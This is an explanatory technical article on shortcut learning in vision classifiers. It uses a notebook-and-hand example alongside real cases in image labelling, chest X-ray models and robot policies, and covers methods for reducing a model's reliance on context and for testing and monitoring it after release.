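### Training an adapter to tolerate missing context

Meivar and Avidan tried to make a network's description of an object change less when its surroundings disappear. They froze the network and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to less than 0.4% of the network's own. They used 25,000 COCO photographs, in two versions each:

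1. The original network receives the object with a margin of 20 to 250 pixels around it.
2. The network with the adapter receives a margin at least 10 pixels narrower, which can be zero.
3. Training moves the adapted network's description of the narrow view towards the original network's description of the wide view, and away from its descriptions of other photographs.

The area outside the margin is randomly made grey, black, blurred or noisy so that the adapter does not learn to handle only one kind of fill.

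When only the object was visible, a standard vision transformer kept 60% of its accuracy in searches for objects of the same category without the adapter, and 64% with it. The adapter raised the share kept from 46% to 51% for SigLIP2-L and from 28% to 44% for EVA-02-MIM. It didn't make any of the three models less accurate on full photographs.

The adapter also improved searches for one particular object in cluttered scenes. In those searches, removing the surroundings lowered SigLIP2-L's score by 7.6 points without the adapter and by 0.8 with it. To check that the improvement did not come from extra training alone, Meivar and Avidan trained another adapter on the same photographs with ordinary changes to the whole image, such as cropping. That adapter lowered SigLIP2-L's score on full photographs from 81.8 to 62.6, while the one trained on narrow and wide views raised it to 86.2.

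On another dataset, ILIAS, only EVA-02-MIM clearly improved, by 19.3 points. The changes for the other two networks were too small to distinguish from zero.

The adapter may learn to infer an object's usual surroundings from the object itself, because training rewards it for reproducing a description that includes the surroundings. A notebook on an empty shelf might then get a description much like that of a notebook with a hand. That would help when the hand is missing, but not necessarily when a hand is present and misleading. The better results in cluttered scenes suggest that the adapter does more than this, but Meivar and Avidan did not test misleading objects separately.

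This training requires outlines of the target objects, but the developer does not need to label hands or know that hands are the problem. However, the adapter does not change how later programs use the features, so a classifier trained on them could still give the hand too much weight.

### Choosing between the object and the whole photograph

Janouskova and colleagues left the decision until the model has seen the photograph. Their method, RCOR, classifies the object and the full image separately and then picks one of the two answers. A detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each an objectness score, w, without naming it. The classifier then labels the contents of each box with a confidence, p. RCOR picks the box with the largest product, w × p, and applies this rule:

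use the box's answer if w × p for that box > w₁ × p for the full image; otherwise use the full image's answer

Here w₁ is the highest objectness score of any box in the photograph. The table shows the rule applied to invented scores for a classifier that relies heavily on hands and has classes for menus and paperbacks. In every photograph, w₁ is 0.7.

| Photograph | Best box | Full image | Final answer |
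|---|---|---|---|
| Clear notebook on a shelf | Notebook: 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 | Carton: 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 | Notebook, correct |
| Blurred notebook under a hand | Menu: 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | Notebook: 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.48 | Notebook, correct |
| Hand holding a clear paperback | Paperback: 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 | Notebook: 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 | Paperback, correct |
| Hand on an empty desk | Glove: 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 | Notebook: 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 | Notebook, wrong |

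The first three rows show the behaviour that both sides of the dispute want, where context decides the answer only when the object is unclear. The last row shows that RCOR does little about false alarms from context alone, because there is no clear object to override the full-image prediction. The correct answer in the third row also depends on the classifier's confidence being reasonable. If it gave "notebook" 0.95 for the full image, RCOR would choose the wrong answer.

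Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with the ImageNet classifier ConvNeXt and the vision-language model SigLIP2. The table shows accuracy in percent. The animal photographs come from a dataset that separates common backgrounds from rare ones, and Hard ImageNet contains classes with especially strong links to their surroundings.

| Photographs | ConvNeXt, full image | ConvNeXt, object | ConvNeXt, RCOR | SigLIP2, full image | SigLIP2, object | SigLIP2, RCOR |
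|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |

RCOR was at least as accurate as the better of the two predictions it combines in every case except SigLIP2 on Hard ImageNet, where the detector often failed to find the right object. When the researchers gave the detector the correct class name, the combined prediction was more accurate than the prediction from the full image.

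Much of ConvNeXt's improvement may come from enlarging the object rather than hiding its background. Cropping to the centre of the photograph, the usual way to test such classifiers, raised its accuracy on rare backgrounds from 71.6% to 76.7%, only one point below RCOR. Finding the object mattered more on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, where the centre crop reached 13.8% and RCOR 25.6%.

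When backgrounds are systematically misleading, RCOR loses part of the benefit of looking only at the object. On Spawrious, the dog-breed dataset with switched backgrounds, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% with the full image and 94.3% with the dog alone, after training on cropped dogs. RCOR scored 83.0%, because the full-image prediction was sometimes wrong but more confident than the dog-only prediction. On a dataset of fungi, where surroundings help identify the species, the full image scored 47.6%, the fungus alone 45.0% and RCOR 48.2%.

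A developer can use RCOR without knowing that hands are the problem and without retraining the classifier. The detector must still find the notebook, and a box around a notebook under a hand will include some of the hand. If a pen is lying on the notebook, the pen's box could be selected instead, producing the answer "ballpoint pen".

### Learning the hand's value again in each setting

RCOR decides one photograph at a time, with no information about how often hands accompany notebooks in the place where it is used. The method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, described earlier, estimates this from a batch of unlabelled photographs. It uses this formula to correct the provisional labels based on the page alone:

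P(notebook given hand) = (share of hand photographs labelled "notebook" + c₀ − 1) ÷ (c₀ + c₁ − 1)

Here c₁ is the share of photographs with notebooks that the provisional labels get right, and c₀ is the share of photographs without notebooks that they get right. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.9. If the program labels 35% of an office's photographs with hands "notebook", the corrected probability of a notebook in those photographs is 0.25 ÷ 0.7, or 0.36. If it labels only 17% of the café's photographs with hands "notebook", the corrected probability is 0.07 ÷ 0.7, or 0.10. If notebooks also appear in 10% of all the café's photographs, seeing a hand there doesn't change the probability that a notebook is present.

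The program then combines the two clues:

odds given page and hand = odds given page × odds given hand ÷ odds before either

For a blurred page and a hand in the office, this gives odds of 4/9 × 5/9 ÷ 1/9, or 20 to 9, which matches the earlier probability of 0.69. In the café it gives 4/9 × 1/9 ÷ 1/9, or 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, because the hand doesn't change the odds there.

In the coloured-digit test described earlier, ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy. The new method reached 70.6% before adapting and 88.1% afterwards, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled data from the test setting.

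The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where adapting to each style added between 2.1 and 2.9 points. On a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once they were properly tuned.

In one artificial test that broke the proof's assumption of independent clues, adapting still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. The researchers suggest that the test may have broken the assumption only mildly, or that a weaker assumption may be enough.

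The harder requirement is a reliable prediction from the page alone, with probabilities that match how often the prediction is right. To learn to make one, the method compares training collections in which the unstable clue, such as hands, correlates differently with the label. Nobody has to label the hands, but if they predict notebooks equally well in every collection, the method will treat them as stable.

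This approach handles bare hands better than RCOR does, because hands no longer raise the score in the café, where they are no longer a useful cue. RCOR is more practical when photographs arrive one at a time from unknown places, because it doesn't need a batch from the new setting.

### Removing one shortcut among several

A photograph of a notebook may also show a desk, a pen and a lamp, and a model may rely on all of them. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when developers address only one such shortcut. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The classifier had to separate urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A matching object might be a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for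 a country car.

The table shows accuracy on images with the same distribution as the training data, and how many percentage points accuracy dropped when the background, the co-occurring object or both did not match the car. The middle three rows use GroupDRO, a training method that requires labels for the shortcut and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Training | Accuracy, usual mix | Lost with unusual background | Lost with unusual object | Lost with both |
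|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the object doubled the drop in accuracy from an unusual background, and correcting for the background more than doubled the drop from an unusual object. Last-layer retraining showed the same pattern, less strongly. Methods that guess the shortcut from a model's early mistakes also had trouble. The network learned to use the background in its first pass through the data and the object in its second, so a method that checked for mistakes after the first pass mostly corrected for the background.

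Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background. A small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method does not need labels for each photograph, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut to alter. *MiMu* (2025) points out that the pasted objects in UrbanCars have fixed positions and sizes, so results on UrbanCars may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

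Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation for the pattern using a simplified linear model. Every feature has a fixed strength, and the classifier is right if the features pointing to the correct answer outweigh those pointing away from it. Suppose the page has a strength of 3, the hand 2 and the desk 4, and a missing hand or desk counts against "notebook". Training on edited photographs in which hands appear at random removes the hand from the sum. The table shows the totals for four notebook photographs, where a positive total means a correct answer.

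| Photograph | Standard training | Hands random | Desks random | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, hand and desk | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Notebook and hand, no desk | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Notebook and desk, no hand | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Notebook alone | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the hand's influence makes the model miss a notebook held in a hand away from a desk, which it used to recognise. The desk's influence has not grown, but the hand no longer compensates for the desk's absence. By this account, the larger losses in UrbanCars need not mean that the classifier relied more on the remaining shortcut. The worst total never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts. Here, removing the desk's influence alone is enough, because the page outweighs the hand.

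Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed. Alavi put birds on misleading backgrounds and added a watermark as another shortcut. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy on birds whose only misleading cue was the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

One failed prediction is relevant to blurred notebooks. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, the prediction was that correcting for another shortcut would not affect groups whose only misleading shortcuts had already been corrected for. Accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was corrected for. The animals were hard to recognise, and the model had been getting the right answer from the remaining shortcuts.

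Alavi's program looks for shortcuts that nobody has named by comparing captions of photographs the model gets wrong with captions of those it confidently gets right. It then edits the suspected context and measures how much the score changes. On UrbanCars, it identified both the background and the co-occurring object as shortcuts. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with the dataset's exact edits, but only to 72.0% with edits from an image generator. A developer could therefore start without suspecting hands, but would still need a good way to remove them from the photographs.

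Bad edits can do more harm than weak ones. If an editor erases the notebook along with the hand and the label stays "notebook", the model learns to predict "notebook" for an empty desk. In the bird experiment, Alavi corrected for the background alone and deliberately had 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of the model with no correction.

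## Risks in deployment under each reading

A harmful dependence on hands makes the model report notebooks that aren't there and miss ones that are. These errors are more common for people and places where objects usually appear in different combinations from those in the training photographs. Removing a useful dependence makes the model miss notebooks when they are hard to see. Journalists and researchers have documented harmful dependence in image-labelling services, medical models and robots. The evidence that removing useful context harms performance comes mostly from experiments.

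### Google's labels for a hand-held thermometer

The closest real case to the hand and the notebook dates from April 2020, when many countries were checking travellers' temperatures with hand-held thermometers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, gave pictures of these thermometers to Google Vision Cloud, an image-labelling service. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two comparisons. In the first, the service returned "gun" for a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a light-skinned person in a similar picture.

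Those two pictures could have differed in other ways, so the second comparison is more informative. It used one picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, with and without a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand. The label was "gun" without the overlay and "monocular" with it. Both labels were wrong, but only "gun" could lead someone to call the police. The comparison is a context intervention because the overlay changed the hand but not the thermometer. However, it used only one picture, and a flat patch of colour can itself affect a model's output, as grey paint does in masking tests.

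Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. Frey said Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher on bias at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and thought the error might not reflect a statistical bias. Kayser-Bril suspects that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, which is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it.

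By 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. According to Kayser-Bril's later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Google now shows that label only when the software is highly certain. This raises the threshold for one label but does not necessarily change what the model relies on. It probably also hides the label for some real guns. In 2015, after Google Photos labelled two dark-skinned people "gorillas", Google went further and stopped returning that label at all, even for pictures of gorillas.

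The wearer can also affect how a model labels an object. *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* (Wiggers, 2020) reports a test of services from Google, Microsoft and IBM on self-portraits of people in face masks. The services more often mistook the masks for "duct tape" or "fashion accessories" on women, and for "beards" or "facial hair" on men. Something covering the lower half of a face is more likely to be a beard on a man than on a woman, so part of this may be sound use of context, but it still produces different kinds of error for each group.

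### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, has labels for collapsed lungs but none for drains, so the drain is an unlabelled co-occurring object.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on this collection. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain.

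The researchers measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model was worse at detecting the condition in the patients who most needed it found.

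A chest drain is strong evidence of a collapsed lung, and the link holds in most hospitals. But the doctor who inserted the drain already knows about the lung. A cue can therefore be accurate and stable without helping with the task the model is meant for.

Collapsed lungs with drains may also be larger and easier to see, so the gap in AUC does not prove that the model used the drain. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found a similar gap with a network trained on another collection, CheXpert. Its AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without, and when tested on ChestX-ray14 it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

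Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, provide stronger evidence by testing the pairing in both directions. They built training sets in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other X-rays did not. On test images where the collapsed lungs had drains and the other lungs did not, a standard network had an AUC of 0.995. When this pairing was reversed, its AUC was 0.226, meaning that it usually gave a higher score to a healthy lung with a drain than to a collapsed lung without one. The test set had only 100 images, and Kina and Petersen kept only X-rays on which a drain detector was confident, which probably made the drain an unusually easy cue.

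Models that read images and write text can make the same mistake. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung and, when asked for its evidence, cited the chest drain. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model used "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, as one of its main concepts for separating abnormal from normal X-rays. These examples show that newer models can use signs of treatment, but not how often they do.

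### Robots that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. If a task always appeared with the same background in training, the movements can depend on the background instead of the instruction.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested reliance on co-occurring objects with a real two-armed robot. In the training demonstrations, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went to the left, and a green cup on a plain table always went to the right. The SmolVLA-V1 model completed every trial that kept these pairings, but attempted the wrong task every time the instruction contradicted the cup and towel. A closely related model trained on the same demonstrations still succeeded in 47.5% of the contradictory trials, so the data alone did not determine the outcome.

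Errors like these can have physical consequences. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull books from a shelf either horizontally or vertically. Most of the horizontal pulls in the demonstrations had a white background. In front of a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top of the target, which made the upper book fall. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

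A robot can also try to pick up an object that is not there. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, then instructed the robot to put the bottle in a basket. The gripper still moved to the bottle's usual place and closed. When a can of soup stood there instead, the robot took the soup. The models controlling the robots succeed in over 90% of trials on the standard version of the test.

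Robots also go for familiar objects instead of the right one. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three models new instructions in scenes they had trained on. Removing the object used in each scene's training task raised the average success rate from 20% to 40%. Part of that gain could come from having less clutter. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), success fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood near the target, almost entirely because robots went for the wrong object. But *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) suggests that position matters more than clutter or resemblance. Extra objects that looked like the target reduced success only to a limited extent, but success collapsed when an object was in the target's familiar place.

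Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace such failures to the way developers assemble robot data. The largest open collection combines many smaller ones that have their own rooms, camera angles and tasks, with little overlap. The look of a room therefore indicates which tasks are likely. Three models trained on this collection picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from a different part of the data. Failures could be more common in a laboratory or home whose camera angle resembles data collected for other tasks than in one whose camera angle resembles data for the requested task.

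### What goes wrong when useful context is gone

A classifier that ignores context is most likely to miss objects that appear small in the image, such as a notebook at the far end of a room, because context helps most with those. The error doesn't show that a nearby hand would have helped identify the notebook, which may be one reason reports of real incidents are scarce.

The robot experiments show more directly what a model loses when it stops relying on shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues discouraged shortcuts with task scrubbing, which trains the visual part of the model so that a second small network cannot identify the current task from the images. With this method, SmolVLA-V1 on the real robot succeeded in every trial in which the cues contradicted the instruction and in 97.5% of ordinary trials.

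In simulation, the repair sometimes sharply reduced ordinary success. For a larger model, π0.5, ordinary success fell from 66% to 45%, while success with contradictory cues rose from 0% to 28%. Another model's ordinary success fell from 95% to 50%. A robot that only ever encounters the usual pairings would perform worse with either of these repaired models.

Kina and Petersen's remedy for the drain also lowers performance on the usual cases. It corrects the model's score separately for X-rays with and without a drain, so that the drain no longer shifts the odds:

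corrected odds = model's odds × common odds ÷ training odds for that group

Suppose 75% of the training X-rays with a drain showed a collapsed lung, as did 25% of those without one, giving odds of 3 and 1/3. If faint signs in the lung double those odds, the probability of a collapsed lung is 0.86 with a drain and 0.40 without. A program with a cut-off of 0.5 would then miss the untreated patient, who has no drain. If the program started from odds of 1 for both patients, each would get 0.67, which is above the cut-off.

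In the experiment, a correction of this kind raised the AUC from 0.226 to 0.73 on X-rays with either a drain or the disease but not both, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on X-rays with both or neither. A hospital looking for untreated patients loses little of value from that drop, because the higher figure mostly came from detecting drains. The correction also requires a person or another program to record whether each X-ray shows a drain.

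A developer can instead report the target and the co-occurring object separately. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects collapsed lungs and chest tubes as separate findings. It recognised collapsed lungs about equally well with and without tubes, and it found cases that doctors had missed. A hospital could use the chest tube finding to set aside patients already under treatment. A program that detects notebook pages could likewise report "page, 0.31; hand present" and let the user decide how much weight to give the hand.

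### Why the errors are hard to notice

A serious failure can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 also show a drain, which means the patient is already being treated. A model finds 76 of the 80 treated cases but only 10 of the 20 untreated ones, which are the urgent cases. It is also right about 855 of the 900 other X-rays, so its accuracy is 94.1%. If it had found 19 of the 20 untreated cases, its accuracy would have been only slightly higher, at 95.0%.

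*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about seven conditions, with equal numbers of X-rays with and without each condition. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the 432 collapsed lungs. The drain cannot explain this, because in a sample of 150 of these X-rays, Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in more than half and still answered no to every question about a collapsed lung.

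The two models' overall accuracy was 53% and 52%, close to guessing, which should have alerted anyone who checked. In an ordinary hospital collection, high accuracy would hide this failure. If 5% of X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a model that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time. The models' answers also gave no sign of the failure. Both models wrote fluent explanations of why the lung was normal, and Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence was 97.6% on a set where it was right only about half the time.

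People at least notice false alarms. When the classifier misses a notebook on an otherwise empty desk, it produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to check the picture.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

Whether to keep the hand's influence depends partly on which error costs more. A program should report a notebook when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than that of a false alarm:

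probability × cost of a miss > (1 − probability) × cost of a false alarm

This gives the decision threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a page is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. With the earlier numbers, a blurred page has a probability of 0.69 with a hand and 0.17 without one. A program that uses hands will therefore report blurred pages only when there is a hand. A program that ignores hands gives every blurred page a probability of 0.31 and reports them all.

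In an example set of 1,000 photographs of blurred pages, 308 show notebooks. In the office, a hand is five times as likely to appear beside a notebook as beside another item. There, the program that uses hands raises 83 false alarms and misses 123 notebooks. If a missed notebook counts as four false alarms, its weighted total is 83 + 4 × 123, or 575. The program that ignores hands raises 692 false alarms and misses no notebooks, so its total is 692. In the café, where half of the notebooks and half of the other items have a hand beside them, the total is 962 for the program that uses hands and still 692 for the one that ignores them. The table adds two other weightings, with the less serious error counted as 1.

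| Relative costs | Threshold | Office, using hands | Office, ignoring hands | Café, using hands | Café, ignoring hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs four times as much | 0.2 | 575 | 692 | 962 | 692 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 206 | 308 | 500 | 308 |
| A false alarm costs four times as much | 0.8 | 308 | 308 | 308 | 308 |

In the top row, using the hand saves 117 in the office and loses 270 in the café. A developer who doesn't know where the program will run should keep the hand only if the office is at least 70% likely. In the bottom row the hand makes no difference, because no blurred page reaches 0.8 with or without it, though it would matter for clearer pages.

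How common the target is also affects the choice. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* compares two models on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without. One found 57% of the collapsed lungs, and 66% of its alarms were right. The other found 88%, but only 55% of its alarms were right. On that set, the second model is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, a miss would have to be about 136 times as harmful, because far more of the patients would be people without one, who could trigger false alarms.

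A good AUC does not show whether the reliance is useful or dangerous either, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, GPT-5.4 had the best AUC but found very few of the positive cases.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that the company's staff review any alert above a set threshold before it goes to the school. According to the students' complaint, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the software gave the detection 90% confidence and the reviewers passed the alert on.

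School officials recognised the bag and cancelled the gun alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Four students allege that officers pointed guns at them and handcuffed them. A state inspector found no bias in the software and faulted the school's procedures. None of these accounts shows whether the software relied on the student's hand or posture.

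Missed detections matter here too. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, notes that a detector in another district identified six real firearms. A low alert threshold would do little harm if an alert only led a guard to look at a picture, but it is dangerous if an alert can bring armed officers before anyone has checked it.

### What a developer can check before release

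Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for a failing subgroup. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, but they may leave out the one that matters. A reviewer can look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, though a rare pattern is easy to miss. A program can group the test images by their features inside the network and compare the groups' error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, this method produced a high-error group in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method did not separate the important subgroups.

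If the suspected object has no labels, another model can supply them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a detector to label drains in ChestX-ray14. In its own test set, the detector found every drain and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. A developer could label hands in the same way and measure errors separately for notebooks with hands, notebooks alone and hands alone. The four-image test shows whether the hand itself causes the difference in errors.

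The number of unusual photographs limits what such a test can establish. If a classifier makes no errors on 20 photographs of notebooks without hands, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 photographs without an error. The developer would need about 300 more for each camera, room type or skin tone that might affect its accuracy.

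A test can also miss the dependence it seems to measure. Kale and Bajwa replaced each X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label, and separately made slight changes to the original:

grounding = share of answers that change after the swap − share that change after the slight edit

The two better models scored 0.42 and 0.46, and the two that found no collapsed lungs scored below 0.1. But the swap did not control for whether a drain was present. Since most collapsed lungs in this collection have drains, a model that relied only on drains would also change its answers and score well. To rule this out, the tester would have to swap X-rays that either both show a drain or both lack one, where only one shows a collapsed lung.

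Developers can test a model separately only on groups they have recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises separate tests by patient group, medical characteristics and scanning equipment, so developers need that information for every image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a medical model fails do not always match the information developers have. Similarly, the developer of a model that recognises notebooks might record the country and camera for each photograph, while the errors depend on whether people there write at desks or with the notebook on their lap.

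### What to watch after release

Results from one site may not carry over to another. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested a product at hospitals in two countries without changing its threshold. Performance varied enough between centres that the paper recommends local tests before routine use and monitoring afterwards.

The simplest thing to monitor for the notebook classifier is how often hands appear. In the office example, about 17% of images show one. If a new camera shows hands in half of its images, the developer has reason to suspect that the old ratio no longer holds, even before anyone labels the new images. But the count alone doesn't establish whether hands still predict notebooks. To find out, someone has to label a random sample from the new site, including images that raised no alarm, because checking only the alarms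 would miss every notebook the classifier failed to detect.

Complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling. Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist whom Kayser-Bril quotes on the thermometer case, says that by the time someone complains, the model has often already harmed many people. The sampling also has to continue after it finds no problem, because the context can change. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that new treatments can put objects into X-rays that nobody thought to label when designing the test.
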